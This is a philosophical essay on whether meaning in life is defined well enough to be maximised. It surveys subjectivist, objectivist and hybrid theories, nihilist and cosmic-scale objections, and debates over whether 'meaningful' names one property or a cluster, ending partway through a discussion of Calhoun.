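# Can a good life be optimised for, and is meaning in life defined well enough to maximise?

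## What is a meaningful life, and what would maximising it require?

Meaning in life is a topic in ethics and value theory, the branches of philosophy concerned with how to live and what is worth having. Philosophers ask what, if anything, makes a person's life meaningful rather than merely pleasant or morally decent. The question is old, but the academic field is young. Metz (2002), in *Recent Work on the Meaning of Life*, estimated that the field produced about five works a year and called it something of a backwater compared with the study of right action. The literature is now too large for one survey to cover. Most of this work assumes that some lives are more meaningful than others. If so, a person might try to live the most meaningful life open to them, and a planner might try to give other people as much meaning as possible. Both would need a concept of meaning definite enough to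 compare lives.

### Sisyphus, the experience machine and Semmelweis

In the Greek myth, the gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a huge stone up a hill, see it roll back down and start again, for ever. His existence is the stock example of a meaningless one, since the work is dull, hard and futile. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and gave him a substance that made him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought this would turn a wretched existence into a very good one. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, sides with those who think something is still missing, because Sisyphus is no longer bored but his work still achieves nothing. She can imagine the substance working only by deluding him about what stone-rolling is worth or by dulling his mind so that he no longer notices the futility, and it is not obvious that either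 would benefit him.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, makes a similar point. The machine would give a person any experiences she liked while she lay attached to it and did nothing. Such a life could be very happy, but very few philosophers regard it as even a plausible candidate for a meaningful one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last revised June 2026).

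Landau (2022) remarks in *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* that many philosophers would count Ignaz Semmelweis's life as meaningful even if he experienced it as meaningless. In the 1840s Semmelweis insisted, against the medical opinion of his day, that obstetricians wash their hands between surgeries. The practice went on to save millions of lives, but Semmelweis became an outcast in his profession, had a nervous breakdown and was put in an asylum against his will.

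His case requires a distinction between felt and objective meaning. *Felt meaning* is a person's own sense that their life is meaningful. Questionnaires record it, and most psychological research on the subject is about it. *Objective meaning* is meaning that a life has whether or not the person senses it. A life can also have felt meaning without objective meaning. Landau describes a cult member who gives up his critical judgment and gains a sharp sense of purpose from working to enlarge his dishonest guru's collection of Rolls-Royces, and a young man who finds the same sense of purpose in the SS. Anyone who proposes to maximise meaning therefore has to say which kind they are after, since a drug or a cult could raise felt meaning without adding objective meaning.

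*Meaning in life* also differs from the *meaning of life*. The first is the meaningfulness that one person's life can have, and the second is the point, if there is one, of humanity or of the universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* explains that many people think a person can find meaning in her life even if the cosmos has no purpose. Most recent work is about meaning in life, which is the right focus for a question about maximising, because people can make their own lives more or less meaningful through their choices but can't choose how much point the universe has.

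### What most philosophers accept, and who dissents

Most analytic philosophers treat meaning as a *final value*, something worth having for its own sake and not only for what it causes. Money, by contrast, is worth having for what it buys. T. J. Mawson and Joshua Thomas disagree because they think a life can contain kinds of meaning that are neutral or even undesirable. Metz noted in 2002 that calling meaning desirable leaves open whether it is good in itself by definition, and whether it gives anyone an overriding reason to act.

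There is also wide agreement that meaning comes in degrees, so that some parts of a life, and some whole lives, are more meaningful than others. This is compatible with equality, because a person with a less meaningful life can still have the same moral standing as everyone else, and others may even owe her help because her life is less meaningful. But someone can accept that Semmelweis's life was more meaningful than the cult member's without accepting that every pair of lives can be compared in this way, or that the difference in meaning between two lives has a size.

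Finally, most philosophers hold that the concept of meaning differs from those of happiness and moral rightness. The experience machine separates meaning from happiness, at least for those who share the common reaction to it, which Stewart Goetz does not. Examples that separate meaning from rightness include making a scientific discovery and becoming an excellent dancer, which can add meaning to a person's life but have little to do with duty. These distinctions are only between concepts, so a philosopher can accept them and still argue that no wicked life is meaningful, just as one can distinguish the concept of water from that of H2O and then discover that water is H2O.

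It is harder to settle how meaning relates to *well-being*, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Well-being may include friendship or achievement as well as pleasant feeling, and Matthew Hammerton argues that meaning reduces to well-being in this broad sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his view as a minority position and offers cases against it. Van Gogh's life seems to have gained meaning from the reception of his paintings after he died, when it could no longer go better or worse for him. A person also seems able to gain meaning by giving up more well-being than she gets back. These cases challenge Hammerton's view but don't refute it, since some philosophers think that events after a person's death can benefit that person.

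### Theories of what makes a life meaningful

*Supernaturalists* hold that meaning depends on God, an immortal soul, or both. In the oldest version, a life is meaningful only to the extent that it fulfils a purpose God has assigned. Metz points out that God's non-existence would not refute this theory, because it concerns what would make a life meaningful, not whether any life is. He offers a better objection, that someone who is more confident that meaningful lives exist than that God exists has a reason to doubt that meaning depends on God. Most supernaturalists now make the milder claim that God or a soul would add greatly to a meaning people could have anyway, largely because the lives of Einstein, Mandela and Picasso look meaningful whether or not God exists.

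Those who think the natural world can supply meaning disagree mainly about objective value, which is value that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. As Parmer (2021) describes the dispute in *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, one side thinks that nothing can make a life meaningful unless it has some connection with objective value, while the other must hold that things can make a person's life meaningful for her without any such connection.

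*Subjectivists* locate meaning in a person's own attitudes. For Harry Frankfurt, a life is meaningful just to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. For Cheshire Calhoun, meaning depends on the person's judgment that she has good reason to value something highly for its own sake. Both views fit the thought that meaning is what gets a particular person out of bed in the morning, and neither requires a theory of mind-independent value. Subjectivism in this sense concerns the source of meaning and does not equate meaning with felt meaning. On Frankfurt's view, a depressed man who loves his children has meaning in his life even on days when he cannot feel it.

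The standard objection is that if caring about a project were enough, odd projects could give a life as much meaning as medical research does. Charles Taylor imagined a person whose aim is to have exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, and Wolf has a similar example of someone who collects a big ball of string.

Some subjectivists, including Frans Svensson and Raymond Belliotti, are willing to accept that. Others reply that the objection works only against a crude version of the theory, in which satisfying any desire can make a life meaningful. Svensson requires a desire that is part of a person's identity and that she believes makes her life worth continuing. Calhoun's test requires the hair-counter to judge that he has good reason to value the number 3,732, which hardly anyone would. These tests shrink the problem but don't remove it, because a sufficiently strange person could pass either one.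 The subjectivist must then call his life meaningful or explain what is wrong with his judgment without appealing to what hair is really worth. Another option is to replace the individual's attitudes with those of a group, but Wolf doubts that this helps much, because if one person can be mistaken about value, so can five thousand.

*Objectivists* conclude that meaning depends at least partly on value that is independent of anyone's attitudes. Their usual examples are love, moral achievement, enquiry and making art. Thaddeus Metz, a leading objectivist, ties meaning to exceptional uses of human reason. He thinks caring about one's work can add meaning but isn't necessary for it. In his view, Mother Teresa's life would still have been somewhat meaningful if her charity work had bored her.

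Wolf does require a person to care about what they are doing. On her *hybrid view*, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". She imagines that Sisyphus's stone, unknown to him, scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town. His labour then does some good, but because he cares nothing for the town, Wolf sees no more reason than before to call his life meaningful. Semmelweis probably passes her test, whatever he thought of his life by the end, because he fought for his hand-washing rule. Wolf and Metz would disagree about a Semmelweis who washed his hands out of habit and never gave it another thought.

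Objectivism and the hybrid view handle the case of the hair-counter well, but they need an account of objective value. Wolf admits that she has none that satisfies her and calls this an unsolved problem in philosophy. She still thinks it reasonable to rely on particular judgments of worth in the meantime, provided people hold them tentatively.

How to maximise meaning depends on the theory of meaning one accepts. If Frankfurt is right, one way to get more meaning is to care more about whatever is at hand, and the gods' injection made Sisyphus's life more meaningful. On an objectivist theory the injection added no meaning, and a maximiser needs some way to tell how much different pursuits are worth. Wolf's view requires both caring and objective worth, but her slogan does not settle whether a lukewarm interest in great work is more or less meaningful than a passion for minor work.

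### What a maximiser needs

To maximise something is to choose, from the available options, one that has at least as much of it as any other. Philosophers and economists call such an option *optimal*. Maximising meaning has several requirements, each more demanding than the last.

Meaning in life can be maximised only if it makes sense to call a life meaningful. Through much of the twentieth century, many analytic philosophers suspected that only words and sentences can have meaning, and that asking about the meaning of a life misuses the word. If calling a life "meaningful" also misuses the word, then "the most meaningful life" doesn't describe anything.

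Maximising meaning also requires the word to name one property, or several with a fixed way of combining them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups everyday talk of meaning under sense-making, purpose and significance. Suppose one career would give a woman's life a clear purpose but leave it disjointed, while another would make her life coherent but matter less to other people. Without a rule for weighing purpose and significance against coherence, she can say which career does better on each count but not which is more meaningful.

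Maximising also requires that lives can be ranked by how meaningful they are. For a single choice with known results, a ranking is enough, because a person can prefer medicine to collecting string without knowing *how much* more meaningful it is. But the ranking has to cover hard comparisons as well as easy ones. Wolf names Gandhi, Einstein and Cézanne as models of a meaningful life, and it is far from clear which of them should come first, or whether they tie. If neither of two options is better and they are not equally good, a person choosing between them may have no optimal option.

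Choosing under risk requires more than a ranking of outcomes. A young doctor might have to choose between useful general practice and a research career with an even chance of leading to a great discovery or nowhere. She ranks the discovery first, the practice second and the failed research third. If she scores these outcomes 3, 2 and 1 for meaning, research averages 2, the same as general practice. With scores of 10, 2 and 1, research averages 5.5 and is the better choice, while with 3, 2.9 and 1 it averages 2 and is the worse one. All three sets of scores fit her ranking, so an *ordinal* scale of meaning, which gives only the ranking, isn't enough for her to decide. She needs a *cardinal* scale, which also measures the gaps between outcomes.

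A foundation that wants to spread meaning among many people also has to compare a gain in one person's life with a loss in another's, which requires a common unit. If it aims for the largest total, it must be able to add amounts of meaning across people.

If meaning met all these conditions, people *could* maximise it, but it would not follow that they *should*. The two claims are easy to confuse because "more meaningful" sounds like praise. Landau argues that people should sometimes turn down a gain in meaning, since they also want their lives to be happy, free, honest and full of affection, and the gain can come at the expense of some of these. Wolf gives the example of adopting a child with severe disabilities. She thinks this could make a life more meaningful than an easier and safer one, and that there may be no answer to whether it would make the life better for the person living it.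 She also doubts that it makes sense to want as much meaning as possible, even where no other personal good is at stake. Conversely, someone might welcome every addition of meaning to her life and still deny that all lives can be ranked in a single order, in which case "choose the most meaningful one" would be good advice only when the options can be compared.

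## Is the meaning of life a question worth asking?

The first English use of the phrase "the meaning of life" is in Thomas Carlyle's *Sartor Resartus* of 1834, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the noun "meaningfulness" did not appear until 1904. By the mid-twentieth century, a number of philosophers had decided that the phrase was confused. Later critics have mostly granted that the question makes sense and argued that the answer is bleak. These arguments matter to someone who wants to live as meaningfully as possible only if they apply to meaning in a person's life. Several do, while others concern only whether existence, or a life taken as a whole, has a point.

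### Is the question nonsense?

One argument against asking the question is that only words and sentences have meaning, and a life is neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reasoning to analytic philosophers writing in the wake of logical positivism, a movement that dismissed any statement that neither logic nor observation could settle. These philosophers accepted that someone who asks for the meaning of life may be expressing something real, perhaps awe that anything exists, but denied that she is asking a question.

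In ordinary English, things other than words can have meanings. A man who comes home to a ransacked house can ask "What is the meaning of this?", and a watch can mean a great deal to the person who inherited it. Similarly, people who judge that Semmelweis's life was more meaningful than the cult member's are comparing how much each life had of something worth having. If only words could have meanings, that comparison would make no sense either, but a maximiser could avoid the problem by asking which life matters more.

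In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a question exists only where someone could state an answer. He also held that statements can only describe how things are in the world, and that value is not part of the world. On this view, no statement could tell anyone the meaning of life, so there is no question to ask. He concludes in remark 6.521 that the problem of life is solved when it vanishes, and adds that people who came to see the sense of life clearly after long doubt could not say what it was.

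This argument would be a serious problem for anyone trying to maximise meaning, because it applies to comparisons such as "this life is more meaningful than that one" as well as to grand answers. A person might still live well, but nobody could say what she had more of. But Wittgenstein denied on the same grounds that there could be statements of ethics, so anyone who thinks it true that cruelty is wrong already rejects one of his premises. His observation that some people find the sense of life but cannot describe it does not depend on his theory of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several later philosophers, including David Cooper, who hold that something ineffable gives life its meaning.

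A. J. Ayer was the best-known British positivist, and it would be natural to credit him with the argument from grammar. His essay "The Claims of Philosophy" (1947) contains a different one. As Tartaglia, in *Ayer and the Meaning of Life*, reconstructs it, Ayer reasons roughly as follows:

1. People who ask for the meaning of life want a justification of human existence, and an account of how things are would not give them one.
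2. If all events tended towards some end, or if a god had designed them to, that would only be a further fact about how things are.
3. Such an end could justify our existence only if we had chosen it ourselves, and an end we choose can't be the reason why we and the rest of reality exist.
4. So nothing could answer the question.

Ayer supports this with a dilemma about God. If God's purpose is part of the way the world works, people serve it whatever they do. If they can choose whether to serve it, they have no reason to do so unless they independently judge it to be good. He concludes that there is nothing to regret, since it isn't sensible to cry for what is logically impossible.

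Tartaglia rejects the demand that we choose the end our lives serve. He argues that people ask for the meaning of life because they don't know how to live, and that asking makes sense only if they could get the answer wrong. Someone who asks where the cat is doesn't expect the answer to depend on her choice. Similarly, someone who asks for the meaning of life may have to choose whether to live by it, but she doesn't choose what it is. Tartaglia also imagines discovering that the gods of Olympus rule the world, punish disobedience and assure us that they are directing our lives in accordance with life's meaning. He thinks we would have good reason to adopt their goals. This example is weaker than the cat, because fear of punishment gives people a reason to obey without showing that the gods' goals are worth serving, which was the concern of Ayer's dilemma.

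Even if Ayer was right, his argument does not count against meaning in life. He thought that people's actions have meaning for them while they are engaged in their own projects, as most people are most of the time. His view four decades later is harder to reconcile with maximising meaning. In 1988 he denied that there is any general answer to what makes a life meaningful, because the answer depends partly on a person's culture and because being absorbed in a life is different from that life being objectively significant. He noted that bad people have lived intense and significant lives.

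### Mattering, objective value and nihilism

In *Nothing Matters* (1972), first published in 1957, the British philosopher R. M. Hare describes a cheerful young Swiss guest who read Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger* and overnight became convinced that nothing matters. The young man, who had never smoked in the Hares' house, asked for cigarettes, shut himself in his room and came down only for meals, which he ate in silence. Daily Philosophy's *Nothing Matters. Or Does It?* sets out the argument Hare used to change his mind. To say that something matters is to express concern about it, and concern always belongs to somebody. The young man's "nothing matters" could therefore only express his own lack of concern about everything, but he was in fact concerned about many things.

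Hare also asked his readers to picture two worlds in which people care about exactly the same things, one with objective values and one without. He could see no difference between them. John Mackie, who did not believe in objective values either, answered that something backs up people's concerns in the first world and nothing does in the second. Mackie's answer is stronger, because people do wonder whether the things they care about deserve it. If things mattered only because someone cared about them, there would be nothing left to ask about Sisyphus's life once the gods had made him love his stone. Hare's argument therefore assumes something close to subjectivism rather than establishing it. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't threaten a subjectivist who wants to maximise meaning, but an objectivist would lose the standard she hoped to use to judge whether one thing she cares about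 is worth more than another.

*Nihilists* about meaning think that the question makes sense but that nobody's life is or could be meaningful. The traditional argument for this view is that meaning requires God or a soul, and that neither exists. Camus argued this way, as did Tolstoy before his conversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this argument has become less popular as supernaturalists have turned to their milder claim.

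More nihilists today start from an *error theory*, the view that value judgments are attempts to describe objective values, but there are none. Mackie's reason was that such values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson argued that people believe in an objective morality because the belief helped their ancestors to survive, which would explain the belief whether or not it is true. If these arguments succeed, then on an objectivist or hybrid theory, neither medicine nor string-collecting gives a life any meaning. Subjectivist theories such as Frankfurt's are unaffected, because they don't rely on objective value. Anyone who finds error theory persuasive but still thinks some lives more meaningful than others therefore has a reason to become a subjectivist. But the arguments apply to all objective values, so they would equally undermine the claim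 that torture is wrong, and most people will be more confident of that claim than of Mackie's premises.

Other nihilists doubt that people control their lives. They worry that if earlier events necessitate every decision, people deserve no credit for their choices and don't really shape their own lives. Some philosophers reply that determinism is compatible with both responsibility and meaning. Derk Pereboom accepts that determinism would destroy moral responsibility but thinks meaning would survive, because loving someone doesn't require ultimate control over one's decisions. If he is right, a determinist could still seek a more meaningful life but should look for it in love before achievement.

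In his asymmetry argument, David Benatar claims that the pains of existing are a real disadvantage compared with never existing, while the pleasures are no real advantage, because someone who never exists is not deprived of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument would extend from pleasure to meaning. If so, a planner could not justify creating new people by the meaning their lives would contain. Someone who already exists could still compare the lives open to her, because she would be deprived of any meaning she passed up.

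### Nagel's absurd

Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, thinks that life is absurd but that the usual reasons for saying so are bad. One is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that the same reasoning applies in reverse. If so remote a future makes our actions unimportant then, facts about that future are unimportant today, and one of those facts is that our actions won't matter by then. Another is that we are tiny and our lives are short. He replies that an absurd life of seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever, and that we would be no less absurd if we filled the universe. A third is that death leaves every chain of reasons unfinished. Nagel answers that such chains repeatedly end within life. It is reasonable to take aspirin for a headache, or to stop a child putting his hand on a hot stove, without any further purpose.

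His own account begins with everyday absurdity, which he describes as a clash between pretension and reality, as when someone makes an elaborate speech for a motion that has already passed. He thinks every human life contains such a clash. People can't help taking their lives seriously, and they put decades of effort into their careers, health and families. Yet they can also step back and see that they can't defend the standards behind this effort without relying on those same standards. The seriousness and the doubt both persist. A mouse's life is not absurd, because a mouse can't step back and look at itself. Joining a larger cause doesn't remove the absurdity, because a person can step back from the cause too. If we learned that other creatures were raising us for food, serving that purpose would not give our lives meaning.

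Nagel doesn't think this calls for despair, or for the defiance that Camus recommended. He argues that if there is no reason, from the widest viewpoint, to believe that anything matters, then that doesn't matter either, and we can live ironically. A writer on the blog The Underground Thomist objects that if it makes a difference whether we live ironically, heroically or in despair, then something matters after all. This is a fair objection to anyone who ranks irony above despair from the widest viewpoint. Nagel can answer that everyone who takes that viewpoint also returns to a life in which things still matter to them, and that from inside that life irony is easier to live with than despair.

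Someone trying to maximise meaning can accept all of this. By Nagel's account, the string-collector and the medical researcher are both absurd, because both take themselves seriously and could step back and doubt whether they should. Absurdity therefore gives nobody a reason to prefer collecting string to medical research. The doubt does extend to the judgment that medical research is more meaningful. Nagel compares this doubt to scepticism about the external world, which people can neither refute nor live by, and he expects them to return to much the same judgments with less confidence.

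### The point of view of the universe

Benatar thinks that people who are troubled by their smallness are right to be. He grants that a life can have meaning from the standpoint of a person, a society or humanity, but denies that it can have meaning from what Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, which takes in all times and places. What someone does in one society over 75 years is almost nothing on a scale of billions of years and light-years. Benatar regards meaning from this point of view, or *cosmic meaning*, as the greatest kind, so he counts its absence as a real loss.

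Some critics deny that human lives lack cosmic significance. Guy Kahane argues that human beings could have great cosmic significance if nothing else in the universe has a dignity like theirs. Wolf suggests that a life can have it through valuable activities that anyone, anywhere and at any time, could appreciate. Landau replies that cosmic significance would not be a source of meaning, so its absence has no bearing on how meaningful a human life is. Other philosophers accept that it would be good to have but deny that lacking it is bad or regrettable, just as lacking a talent need not be a misfortune. Saul Smilansky sees advantages in being unable to make a cosmic difference. Stephen Maitzen goes furthest and argues that the concept is incoherent, which would mean that Benatar regrets the lack of something nobody could describe.

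Kahane's view has the odd consequence that news of intelligent life in another galaxy would make everyone on Earth less significant. Rivka Weinberg objects to this in *The Meaning of It All* (2026). She accepts that significance is partly relative. For example, a broken knuckle is insignificant to someone who has also been shot in the face. But she thinks each person also has an intrinsic significance that doesn't shrink however many others there are. A murderer can't plead that his crime was insignificant because billions of other people exist. People have this significance wherever they are, including in the cosmos, but Weinberg points out that this adds little because it is the same significance they already had on Earth. She doubts that even miracles would add much, and compares heavenly bliss to a drug trip.

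Her reply to Kahane is convincing, but it doesn't answer Benatar, who can agree that every life has worth because his concern is how much difference a life makes. Landau's reply addresses the central issue, and Nagel's remark about filling the universe supports it. If doing the same things on a larger scale would not make them more meaningful, it is hard to see why doing them on a small scale makes them less so. Even if Benatar is right, a person can still seek as much personal, social and human meaning as she can get, and at worst the most meaningful human life falls short of a standard that no choice of hers could have met.

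Quentin Smith drew a more damaging conclusion from the size of the universe. Suppose that every region of space, or at least every star, has some positive value, that these values add up, and that space is infinite. The universe then already contains infinite value, and adding a finite amount doesn't increase it. If a life can be meaningful only by adding to the value of the world, no life is meaningful. Someone who judged activities by their effect on the total would have no reason to prefer curing a disease to collecting string. One possible reply is that stars and empty space have no value for their own sake. A better one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions, is that meaning comes from being the source of some value, whatever the total, as a doctor is when she helps her patients.

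### Can a whole life have a point?

Weinberg's own pessimism has nothing to do with the cosmos. In *Ultimate Meaning* (2021) she argues that many things people do in their lives have a point but that leading a life does not. By the *point* of an effort she means a valued end that gives someone a reason to make it. The point of building a hut is the shelter, or the person who will enjoy it. Activities that don't aim at completion can have points too. A parent stacks blocks with a child because she values the child and their intimacy, and although she enjoys the intimacy while they play, Weinberg regards it as separate from the stacking. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

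1. An effort has a point only if there is a valued end outside it.
2. Leading a life is an effort of its own, over and above the particular things a person does.
3. That effort takes in everything the person does and everything she values.
4. So no valued end lies outside it, and leading a life has no point.

She calls the missing point *Ultimate Meaning* and contrasts it with *Everyday Meaning*, the value, significance and purpose of what people do within their lives. In her view, God and the afterlife don't supply Ultimate Meaning, because an afterlife would continue the same life and raise the same question. Improving the world doesn't supply it either, because we can imagine the world improved enough and still ask what the rest of our lives is for. Her argument doesn't rely on an endless chain of reasons, and she agrees that taking the aspirin has a point. It doesn't rely on Nagel's step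 backwards either, because she thinks a person can see that living has no point without leaving her own point of view.

Turp, Hollinshead and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Worry, Be Happy*, deny that the point of an activity has to lie outside it. Using an example from Alasdair MacIntyre, they argue that the pleasure of drinking Guinness and the pleasure of swimming at Crane's Beach each belong to their own activity, rather than being one product that a person can get in two ways. The same is perhaps true of the joy of playing with one's child. In *Replies to Critics* (2022), Weinberg answers that this shows only that pleasures vary, and that stacking blocks, smiling and making eye contact are acts, while the intimacy they aim at is a value. Much of this disagreement is about how to describe block-stacking, and it is hard to see what would settle it.

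Their other objection is more promising. Suppose a woman campaigns for justice and the campaign succeeds after her death. Her speeches and protests were part of her life, but the justice was not, so it could be the point of her life as well as of her speeches. Weinberg agrees that the effects lie outside the person, but replies that her argument is about the project of leading a life, whatever one thinks a self is. She says this project includes the value of justice because the woman pursues justice as part of leading her life.

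This reply would make building a hut pointless too. The builder pursues shelter in the course of building, so if pursuing an end were enough to bring it inside the effort, shelter would be inside the building. But Weinberg wants the building to have a point. Pursuing an end therefore can't by itself place it within the effort, and it is unclear why justice in the next century, or a daughter who outlives her mother, should count as part of the effort of leading a life. Weinberg could say that a life differs from a hut because it takes in all of a person's values, whereas building takes in only a few. That is true of the valuing, all of which a person does while she is alive, but not of everything she values. Weinberg needs the stronger claim that a life includes everything the person values, and the hut example gives a reason to doubt it.

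Weinberg may still be right about people whose ends all fall within their own lifetimes. Ayer's proposed consolation, that nobody should regret the impossible, doesn't help them. Weinberg thinks that sad facts warrant sadness whether or not they could have been otherwise, and Turp and colleagues agree that it can make sense to be sad about an impossibility. But they doubt that the impossibility of Ultimate Meaning warrants much sadness, since little is lost if Everyday Meaning includes every good a person could do for anyone, at any time.

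Pomona College's course page *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* records a simpler suggestion, that the point of life is to create Everyday Meaning. This would suit a maximiser, since it makes her policy the point of living. Weinberg would answer that any meaning the maximiser creates falls within the life she is leading. But a maximiser doesn't need the suggestion. Weinberg says that having purposeful projects is much better than having none, and plausibly better the more valuable their ends are. A rat that presses a lever for tastier food has a purpose, but in Weinberg's view the food is a less valuable end than living morally or composing beautiful music. Someone can use that standard to choose between two careers, and can care how the parts of her life fit together, without first finding a reason to lead a life at all.

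## Does “meaningful” name one property or several?

Suppose a woman asks two friends whether medicine or politics would make her life more meaningful. One recommends medicine because she would help more people. The other recommends politics because it would continue what she has done since school. The friends may disagree about which career is more meaningful, in which case at least one of them is wrong, or they may be answering different questions, in which case both could be right.

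Philosophers who work on this problem separate the concept of meaning from theories about what gives a life meaning. Metz (2019), in *Recent Work on the Meaning of "Life's Meaning"*, lists theories on which a life is meaningful if the person fulfils God's purpose, gets what she deserves in an afterlife, becomes virtuous, benefits others, or acts on her considered view of what is worthwhile. He asks what makes these five theories rival views of the same thing rather than views of five different things. The concept has to include something that supporters of all five theories accept.

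According to Metz, most philosophers until recently agreed that meaning is a final value that Sisyphus's life lacks, and that it belongs chiefly to people's voluntary choices. They also expected to find it in "the good, the true, and the beautiful" (love and morality, enquiry, and creative work). This identifies the topic without defining it. Someone could accept all of it and still not know whether a friendship or a discovery adds more meaning, because the list only gives examples.

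### A cluster of ideas

Metz, Joshua Seachris and T. J. Mawson have all defended the view that the examples have no single thing in common. On this *cluster view*, "meaningful" covers several overlapping ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists fulfilling higher purposes, meriting great esteem or admiration, having a noteworthy impact, transcending one's animal nature, making sense, and having a compelling life story. A life can be meaningful without having all of these, just as members of a family can look alike without all sharing any one feature. Semmelweis had a great impact and deserves admiration, so on the cluster view his life can be meaningful even if, having ended in disgrace, it doesn't make a compelling story.

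This view explains why so many one-idea definitions sound right at first and then run into counterexamples, since each picks out a real part of the cluster and leaves out the rest. But a cluster that is good enough for sorting lives into meaningful and meaningless ones may not be good enough for ranking them, which a maximiser needs to do. Decathletes have a total score only because officials have drawn up tables that convert seconds and metres into points, and different tables would sometimes produce a different champion. Nobody has drawn up such tables for purpose, impact and intelligibility, and the ordinary use of "meaningful" is very unlikely to supply them.

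### Single-property definitions

If all talk of meaning were about one property, we wouldn't need to convert between different kinds of meaning. Frank Martela proposes that the property is making a contribution. This implies, as expected, that Semmelweis's life was meaningful and that the life of the man who counts his hairs is not, and contribution at least seems to come in degrees. Martela thinks that people who talk about integrity, autonomy or being true to oneself are talking about authenticity instead. But Calhoun (2022) points out in *Theorizing About Meaning in Life* that Martela also concedes that one could reasonably divide theories of meaning into theories of authenticity and theories of contribution, which comes close to conceding that the word has two senses.

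Calhoun also doubts that friendships and family relationships are meaningful only because of what a person contributes to others' lives. Friends do contribute to each other's lives, but they also share trust, memories and projects, and each gets something out of the friendship.

Neil Levy's proposal that meaning is about transcending one's limits and Robert Nozick's related idea that it is about connecting with valuable things beyond oneself both account for friendship better. But they are too general to give much guidance. Growing a garden, raising a child and proving a theorem all connect a person with something good beyond herself, and it isn't obvious which does so most. Charles Taylor's version, on which meaning is about being devoted to or in awe of superior goods, does suggest a way to rank lives, but we would have to rank the goods first.

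A definition can also cover too much. Wim de Muijnck defines the meaningful as whatever matters, or could matter, to a creature that can feel, and accepts that a sandwich is significant because it invites eating. Joshua Thomas holds that having beneficial effects is enough for meaning, and accepts that gravity has a meaningful effect on our existence because it stops us floating off into space. Neither claims that his definition captures the only sense in which a human life can be meaningful. Metz replies that people try to make their children's lives more meaningful for the children's sake, whereas nobody would do this for the sake of gravity or a sandwich. This seems right. Someone who wants a more meaningful life wants something worth having for its own sake, so a definition that applies equally well to a sandwich doesn't describe what she wants to maximise.

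### Meaning as making sense

The most ambitious attempts to find a single property start from language. Several philosophers think that asking about the meaning of a life is much like asking what a word means, which is asking how to interpret it. Seachris, who earlier helped develop the cluster view, now believes that people who ask about life's meaning are asking one question, which comes from a wish to fit everything together. They want to make sense of purpose and significance, among other things, and the meaning is the framework in which these make sense. In a later paper, Thomas says they are asking for information about what caused a life, what effects it had, what the person was aiming at, what its story was and what it symbolised. Alan Goldman also connects meaning with intelligibility.

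Charles Repp explains meaning in life in terms of the meaning that signs have, as when smoke means fire or a frown means sadness. In his view, a person lives meaningfully to the extent that she perceives what things signify. Examples would include a believer who reads nature as evidence of the supernatural and an artist who conveys the significance of a war in a painting.

Prinzing's formula in *The Meaning of 'Life's Meaning'* is more general. He holds that X means Y if and only if Y is a correct interpretation of X, that is, a correct answer to some interpretive question about X. Such questions about a life might include "What was she trying to do?" and "What difference did she make?" Prinzing argues that the formula explains the many ways people talk about life's meaning, as well as findings from psychology.

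He may well have found what unites the uses of the word, but the formula unites them by leaving the question unspecified, and different questions have different answers. It also isn't clear that what the formula defines comes in degrees. "She was trying to cure malaria" and "She was trying to count blades of grass" can be equally correct interpretations, but a maximiser needs to know why the first describes a more meaningful life.

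Metz has three objections to the claim that meaning is, by definition, a matter of making sense. One is that some philosophers believe that what ultimately gives life meaning is ineffable, and a definition shouldn't make their view a contradiction. This objection is fairly weak, because people can ask for an explanation even if no one can give it.

Metz next considers Shakespeare, whose life seems to have gained meaning from the influence his plays had long after his death, when he could no longer make sense of anything. One could reply that other people have made sense of his life for him. So Metz imagines that someone else wrote the plays and nobody found out. Readers would then have been making sense of Shakespeare's life instead of the real author's, but the real author's life would still have gained meaning.

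In his last example, you hear a child screaming in a burning house, risk your life and save the child. The rescue might be out of character and so fit badly into your story, or your society might not value children of the child's ethnic group. You might also never think about the rescue afterwards. It still seems meaningful, because you acted and the child lived. Thomas could answer that information about these effects exists whether or not anyone thinks about it. But this helps only because the effects are worth caring about, so it is simpler to say that the effects matter than that information about them does.

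According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Iddo Landau objects that meaning is good for its own sake, and that defining it in terms of making sense can't capture this. A historian might explain where the beliefs of the young man who found his purpose in the SS came from, what he wanted and what he did, but the explanation wouldn't make his life any better. Thomas can accept this, since he already allows kinds of meaning that aren't desirable. Metz suggests separating a descriptive sense of "life's meaning" from an evaluative one, and he accepts that making sense is one of the things people are looking for, "as part of an amalgam of ideas". His suggestion seems sensible, since the descriptive sense alone gives no one a reason to want more meaning.

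### Why theorists accuse each other of changing the subject

Splitting the phrase in two implies that some of these philosophers have been discussing different things. Calhoun noticed how often philosophers in the field accuse each other of this, and her paper tries to explain why. She distinguishes thinking a theory inadequate from what she calls *deep dissatisfaction*, which is thinking that it isn't a theory of the subject at all. Someone who hears democracy defined as citizens voting may find the definition too simple, but will recognise it as an account of democracy. Philosophers of meaning often don't recognise a rival theory as an account of meaning. Calhoun had worried that objectivist theories are really about excellent or significant lives. Antti Kauppinen answered that her own theory comes close to describing mere satisfaction with life. Stephen Kershnar asked how meaning, as Metz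 explains it, differs from intrinsic value. Metz treats Wai-hung Wong as having confused meaningful lives with worthwhile ones.

Moral philosophers disagree just as stubbornly but seldom accuse one another of this, apart from special cases such as ethical egoism. Calhoun thinks this is because they agree about what a moral theory has to achieve. They share many verdicts about particular cases, so almost all of them would count it against a theory if it allowed doctors to harvest one person's organs to save several others. They agree that moral judgments have to be justifiable to other people. They also agree that the purpose of these judgments is to justify the demands people make on each other and the blame and punishment they direct at those who don't meet them.

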